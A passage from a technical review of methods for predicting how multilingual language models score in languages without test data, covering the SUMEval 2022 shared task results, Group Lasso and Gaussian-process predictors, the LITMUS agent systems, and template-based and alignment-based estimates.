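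Five teams entered and predicted scores for XLM-R and Microsoft's T-ULRv6, first on seen languages and then on unseen ones. The overview by Ahuja and colleagues gives the errors for all the teams. The table shows LITMUS and the two winners. PICT, from the Pune Institute of Computer Technology, had the lowest error on seen languages, and GMU, from George Mason University, had the lowest on unseen ones.

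| Task and model | LITMUS, seen | PICT, seen | LITMUS, unseen | PICT, unseen | GMU, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA, T-ULRv6 | 35.1 | 1.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| TyDiQA, XLM-R | 38.1 | 1.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| UDPOS, XLM-R | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| WikiANN, XLM-R | 1.7 | 1.1 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| XNLI, T-ULRv6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
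| XNLI, XLM-R | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Overall average | 1.8 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 7.3 |

LITMUS was off by 35 to 38 points on TyDiQA. Ahuja and colleagues point out that this task had the fewest training configurations, 26, and suggest that the winning teams did better by learning from all the tasks together. The shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the error, because XNLI had only 40 configurations and LITMUS did well on it. In the translation study, predicting the average gave an error of 7.8 on TyDiQA, though for a different model. LITMUS's error was more than four times as large, which suggests a fault in its setup.

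The overview says that PICT reduced the LITMUS error on seen languages by 64%, but its table shows a fall from 1.8 to 1.1 points, a reduction of 39%. The 64% may come from dividing the difference by PICT's error instead of the LITMUS error, or it may refer to a different run. The PICT team's paper, *To Train or Not to Train* (Patankar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2022), lists a best error of 0.7 points, which would be a reduction of about 61%, or possibly 64% before rounding.

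Most of PICT's advantage came from TyDiQA, which accounted for fewer than 2% of the predictions on seen languages. The overall average counts every prediction equally. Without the TyDiQA predictions, the LITMUS average would have been about 1.2 points and PICT's would still have been about 1.1.

On unseen languages, the overview shows PICT doing worse than LITMUS, with an error of 10.4 points compared with 8.8. Patankar and colleagues report a better run at 8.2, which would put PICT slightly ahead. Either way, its success on seen languages didn't carry over. The run with an error of 0.7 used no information about how languages resemble each other. Its inputs were the model, the task and the amount of data in each pivot, and it produced a separate prediction for each of 40 known languages. Such a system can do very well on those languages but can't make predictions for any others.

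*The GMU System Submission for the SUMEval 2022 Shared Task* (Akter and Anastasopoulos, 2022) describes a system that combines XGBoost with a neural network and adds features such as the target language's script. The system reduced the average error on unseen languages by 17%. The gain came from WikiANN, while LITMUS remained more accurate on UDPOS and on XNLI with XLM-R. Anastasopoulos also helped organize the competition.

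For 11 of the 17 unseen WikiANN languages, GMU's error was below 5 points. The exceptions were Amharic, Kyrgyz, Malagasy, Oriya, Pashto and Sindhi, with the largest error, about 25 points, for Oriya. Since the average error over all 17 languages was 8.7 points, these six must have averaged more than 15. Ahuja and colleagues see the result as promising, but a developer has no simple way to tell in advance which languages the method will predict badly. The overview also gives no mean baseline, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the predictors and how much from similar scores across languages.

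### Tests on newer models

The 2026 successor to LITMUS, which uses language-model agents to search published papers, had errors of a similar size. Mittal and colleagues tested it on 1,500 questions across six tasks, hiding some of the papers that contained the answers. On the half of the questions whose answer was a score, the average error was 10.4 points, rising to 11.9 when the agents had no results for the target language or for the model's family.

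Even when the papers included results for the same language and model family, the error was 9.4 points. Published scores are noisy because papers test different versions of a model in different ways. GPT-4.1, given the same evidence but no agents or tools, was off by 16.5 points. The comparison did not include a mean baseline.

The other questions asked for the best model or language, and the agents got 21.6% of them right. This is consistent with the high ranking accuracy from 2021, because picking the best of several options is harder than ordering two. The result shows that a system can predict scores with moderate error and still usually fail to find the best option.

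*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) had better results with school mathematics. It tested recent open-weight models on matching word problems in 15 languages, then left out one language at a time and predicted the models' scores in that language from features such as model size, the amount of web text in the language and its grammatical distance from English. The average error for a particular model in an unseen language was 6.0 points, 39% lower than the mean baseline's.

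Using matching problems across languages probably helped the predictions, because differences in difficulty between test sets could not distort the scores. Predictions might be worse for ordinary benchmarks, which have different questions in each language. Even with matching problems, some predictions were far off. For example, the Swiss model Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, compared with a predicted 75%.

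Most of the remaining error came from how individual models behave in particular languages. The language features explained 92% of the variation in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation specific to each pairing of model and language. The researchers could therefore predict a language's average score across all the models to within 3.2 points, but had more trouble predicting which model would do badly in it.

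A small test in the target language made the predictions more accurate. Enevoldsen and colleagues used templates, which are word problems with names and numbers that can be changed to make new versions. Adding results from ten templates in that language reduced the error for one model from 6.0 points to 4.2.

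## Predicting when a task has few known scores

A predictor has little data to learn from when a task has test sets in only ten languages. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studied 11 tasks and fine-tuned models only on English, so each target language supplied one score per task. Seven of the tasks had ten target languages or fewer, and on those, XGBoost's predictions of XLM-R's score in an unseen language were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the mean baseline.

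A linear model can go wrong in the same way. The researchers described each language with nine features. If a task has ten languages and one is left out, a linear model with nine features and a constant can match the remaining nine scores exactly, even if the features are unrelated to performance.

More scores for the same task would help, but they require new test sets. Researchers have instead tried making predictions using scores from other tasks, results in published papers, and small amounts of text in the target language.

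### Learning from other tasks

The main method in the 2022 study was Group Lasso. It fits a linear model for each task, multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. It fits all 11 models together, with a penalty that makes them favour the same features:

penalty = λ · (the sum, over all features, of √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₁₁²))

Here *w*₁ to *w*₁₁ are one feature's weights in the 11 tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose shared vocabulary has a weight of 3 in one task and 0 in the others. Giving it a weight of 1 in a second task raises its term in the sum from 3 to √10, or about 3.16, whereas giving a weight of 1 to a feature that no task uses adds 1. The model therefore uses a new feature only if it improves the fit a lot, usually in several tasks at once. A coincidence among one task's ten scores is rarely enough. Each task still has its own weights,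 so a feature can matter more in one task than in another.

The researchers also tried two other ways of sharing evidence. Matrix factorization arranges the scores in a table of tasks and languages and fills the gaps by describing each task and each language with five hidden numbers. Gaussian process regression predicts a score from those of similar languages, and the multi-task version also learns which tasks are similar.

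These are the average errors, in points, for XLM-R in unseen languages. Plain Lasso is a linear model for a single task, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

| Method | All 11 tasks | Seven tasks with ten languages or fewer | Four tasks with more languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | 6.9 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| The language's average score on the other tasks | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
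| XGBoost, one task | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Lasso, one task | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Group Lasso | 5.2 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Matrix factorization | 5.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, multi-task | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

Sharing evidence across tasks helped only where scores were scarce. XGBoost did best on the four larger tasks. The pattern was similar in the survey paper by Ahuja and colleagues, where Group Lasso beat XGBoost on three of four datasets but lost on XNLI, which had the most languages.

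Mewsli-X, which tests whether a model can match a name in a text to the right entry in a database, accounts for about 80% of the Gaussian process's improvement over Lasso on the small tasks. On the other six small tasks, the Gaussian process reduces the average error only from Lasso's 3.3 points to 3.0, and Group Lasso does better, at 2.8.

Ahuja and colleagues then ran a harder test, closer to a developer's situation. They trained the predictors for a task only on languages in classes 4 and 5 of the resource classification, and predicted the scores of all the others. Lasso and XGBoost did worse than the mean baseline for XLM-R. Group Lasso's error was lower than the best single-task method's, by about 18% for XLM-R and about 11% for mBERT.

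In both tests, though, the held-out language's scores on other tasks remained available. When the researchers hid Swahili's XNLI score, for example, the predictor could still learn from Swahili's scores elsewhere. A language's scores on other tasks are informative enough that averaging them, without using any features, did slightly better than XGBoost overall. Errors also tended to be smaller for languages that appeared in more tasks, although the correlation was modest (-0.39).

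A language with no test set in any task would get less help. It could still benefit from the better choice of features, but the study did not measure how much, because it never removed a language from every task at once.

### Which features mattered

The 2022 study added tokenizer quality and geographic distance, which were not among the four features that Srinivasan and colleagues used in 2021. A tokenizer is the program that splits words into subwords. One measure of its quality is the average number of subwords per word, and another is the share of words that it splits. If it splits four words into 1, 1, 2 and 4 pieces, the first measure is 2 and the second is 0.5. Higher values mean that the tokenizer breaks the language into smaller fragments.

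Ahuja and colleagues estimated how much each feature moved Group Lasso's predictions. For XLM-R, the results were:

- **Geographic distance from English** mattered in every task, more than any other measure of how related two languages are.
- **Shared vocabulary** mattered most for matching texts across languages and classifying sentences.
- **The share of split words** mattered most for tagging words, finding names and answering questions, where the model has to label or locate individual words.
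- **The amount of pre-training text** mattered for XNLI and several other tasks, but little for tagging words or finding names.

Group Lasso ignored the 2021 score for how well the pre-training text covers a language's grammatical traits. It also ignored the average number of subwords per word and whether a language belongs to the same family as English.

For mBERT, geographic distance accounted for 33% of the total importance in Mewsli-X, but only 2% in MLQA, a question-answering dataset, and 1% in Tatoeba. Shared vocabulary was the most important feature in eight of the 11 tasks. The paper describes these results as similar to those for XLM-R, but they differ greatly, and its conclusion that geographic distance is important in all tasks holds only for XLM-R.

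Even a consistent ranking would not show what causes good transfer, because the features overlap. Languages spoken far from England tend to share less vocabulary and grammar with English, and many have less text on the web. When several features carry the same information, Lasso methods tend to keep one and drop the rest. This probably explains why Group Lasso used the share of split words for XLM-R but the average number of subwords for mBERT. Geographic distance also has an advantage unrelated to transfer, because URIEL has locations for all its languages but lacks syntactic data for many of them.

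Experiments are better evidence of cause. Ahuja and colleagues cite one in which Karthikeyan K and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language that shared no subwords with the target languages. Transfer was only slightly worse than from English, so shared vocabulary may predict transfer well without being a major cause of it.

This matters for the paper's practical advice, which is to develop labelled data in at least one pivot language per region. The study used only English as a pivot, so it can't show that a closer pivot would help. In the survey paper, Ahuja and colleagues did compare nine pivots for question answering. XGBoost predicted that Finnish, Indonesian, Arabic and Russian would all give higher average scores than English across the languages mBERT covers, but most of the languages mBERT covers had no test set to check these predictions against.

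There is suggestive evidence that tokenizers affect performance. XLM-R usually beats mBERT, but in Chinese and Japanese it does up to 20 points worse at tagging words and finding names, and its tokenizer splits these two languages far more than mBERT's does. In newer models, Enevoldsen and colleagues found no clear effect from how heavily a model splits a language compared with other models. How heavily models in general split a language correlated so closely with its grammatical distance from English (0.8) that they could not separate the two effects. Settling the question would require retraining a model with a different tokenizer and keeping everything else the same.

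### Finding scores in published papers

Papers report many scores that nobody has gathered into one table. *LITMUS++* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for them. A user might ask how well GPT-4o translates Amharic. One language-model agent splits the question into hypotheses. An invented example is that the score will be close to the one for Tigrinya, a related language. A separate group of agents investigates each hypothesis.

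Within a group, one agent plans the work, one finds papers and extracts results, and one consults a collection of notes on multilingual evaluation. Another writes code that can fit a small regression to the retrieved scores, much as LITMUS did. A supervising agent adds hypotheses where evidence is missing and drops hypotheses that don't help. A final agent combines the findings into a prediction with citations.

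Mittal and colleagues kept this design in LITMUS (Re)Agent, the 2026 version, and added more notes, better prompts and access to URIEL's language features. The weak point is the code, which ran successfully in only 30.6% of conversations, or 54.6% with retries, so many predictions probably did not come from a working regression.

Their 1,500 test questions cover five scenarios, which differ in the evidence left after the researchers hid some of the papers. Each scenario has 50 questions for each of the six tasks. These are the average errors on the questions that ask for a score:

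| Evidence available | (Re)Agent | LITMUS++ | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language, same model family | 9.4 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Same language, other model families | 10.3 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| A similar language, same model family | 9.0 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| Only distant languages, same model family | 11.7 | 12.2 | 19.1 |
| Other languages, other model families | 11.9 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| Overall | 10.4 | 12.7 | 16.5 |

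(Re)Agent did slightly better with results from a similar language than with results from the target language itself. Noise in published scores may be part of the reason, but each scenario also has different questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

The overall lead over GPT-4.1 comes mostly from one task, code generation:

| Task | (Re)Agent | LITMUS++ | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
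| Code generation | 14.2 | 21.1 | 39.8 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 20.0 | 28.8 | 18.2 |
| Question answering | 9.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Text classification | 7.9 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Summarization | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Translation | 6.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Without code generation, the simple average error over the other five tasks is 9.7 points for (Re)Agent and 10.6 for GPT-4.1, a much smaller gap. The paper's detailed results list higher summarization errors, 6.5 and 9.6. Using those would raise the averages to 10.0 and 11.1, widening the gap only slightly.

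The same is true of the questions that ask for the best model or language. (Re)Agent answered 21.6% of these questions correctly overall and 55.3% in code generation, but averaged only about 15% on the other five tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1. A single agent with the same kinds of tools reached 20.1% overall, so splitting the work among many agents added little here.

Neither paper tested a simple average of known scores, which might also have done well. The LITMUS++ paper reports an earlier test with 300 questions, in which errors fell when the papers covered neither the language nor the model. The researchers explain that most systems predicted low scores in those cases. If those predictions were often close, predicting the same score every time might also have worked well.

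### Does the system help people predict?

Mittal and colleagues also asked four undergraduates and four people with NLP experience to predict code-generation scores. Each participant had five questions to answer with general chatbots, then five others with (Re)Agent. With (Re)Agent, their average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.4 on a scale of 0 to 5, and they rated their predictions as better justified. The undergraduates took more than twice as long with (Re)Agent, 13.7 minutes per question instead of 5.9, while the experienced group took about the same time with both.

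The paper doesn't report whether the predictions became more accurate, only that five of seven participants thought they did. Participants also used the tools in a fixed order, so practice or easier questions could explain some of the change.

Participants' greater confidence may be a problem. The share of answers for which they would be "very" surprised to be off by five points rose from 7.5% to 25.7%. The researchers treat this as an improvement, but (Re)Agent's average error in code generation was 14.2 points, so a five-point error should not be surprising.

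### Testing a few items in the target language

A developer who can get even a few test items in the target language can combine them with a prediction. Enevoldsen and colleagues did this with their mathematics templates. Besides the features, their statistical model includes adjustments for each language model, template, language, and pairing of language model and language.

For an untested language, the adjustments for the language and its pairings are unknown, so the researchers set them to zero. This costs little when predicting a language's average score, which the features explain well, but more when predicting one model's score. Test results in the language make it possible to estimate the missing adjustments:

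| Templates tested in the language | Error for one model | Error for the average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Using only one or two templates made the predictions worse, probably because the statistical model assumes a template is equally hard in every language, apart from the language's general difficulty. The researchers found that some templates are unusually hard in particular languages. If the only template tested in Danish is one of these, the model overestimates how hard Danish is in general. With ten templates, these effects mostly cancel out.

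Combining the two kinds of evidence seems to work better than using either alone. A score from ten templates without any prediction has a standard error of about 7.3 points, or an average error of roughly 5.8 points if the errors follow a bell curve. The combination has an average error of 4.2 points.

The researchers tested 20 versions of each of the ten templates, or 200 problems in total, though they found that more versions of the same template add much less information than new templates. Someone who knows the language also has to check the translations. In Icelandic, machine-translated templates did not give the same average scores as checked ones, even allowing for a one-point difference.

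### Looking inside the model

Parallel text, the same sentences in several languages, offers another kind of evidence and needs no labels for the task. In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) ran 997 sentences in 44 languages through six language models and recorded each model's internal representation of every sentence, a long list of numbers. They then measured alignment, or how closely the representations in each language matched those of the English versions. One way to do this is to find the English sentence with the most similar representation to each sentence and count how often it is the correct translation.

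Models tended to do better in languages more closely aligned with English. The correlation between alignment and accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 for reading comprehension and from about 0.68 to 0.97 for sorting texts by topic.

A single strong feature like this would suit a task with few known scores, because a straight line has only two values to fit, while a linear model with nine features has ten. But Al Ali and colleagues report correlations, not prediction errors, and predictions can still be off by several points when the correlation is high. The correlations are also the best from 27 ways of measuring alignment, and the best way differed between models, so a developer choosing one in advance should expect weaker results. The parallel sentences came from the same domain as the test texts, which may have raised the correlations further.

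The stronger measures also require access to the model's internal representations, which developers of closed models don't normally provide. For those models, Al Ali and colleagues suggest a measure based only on the tokenizer, but it was considerably less accurate on both tasks.
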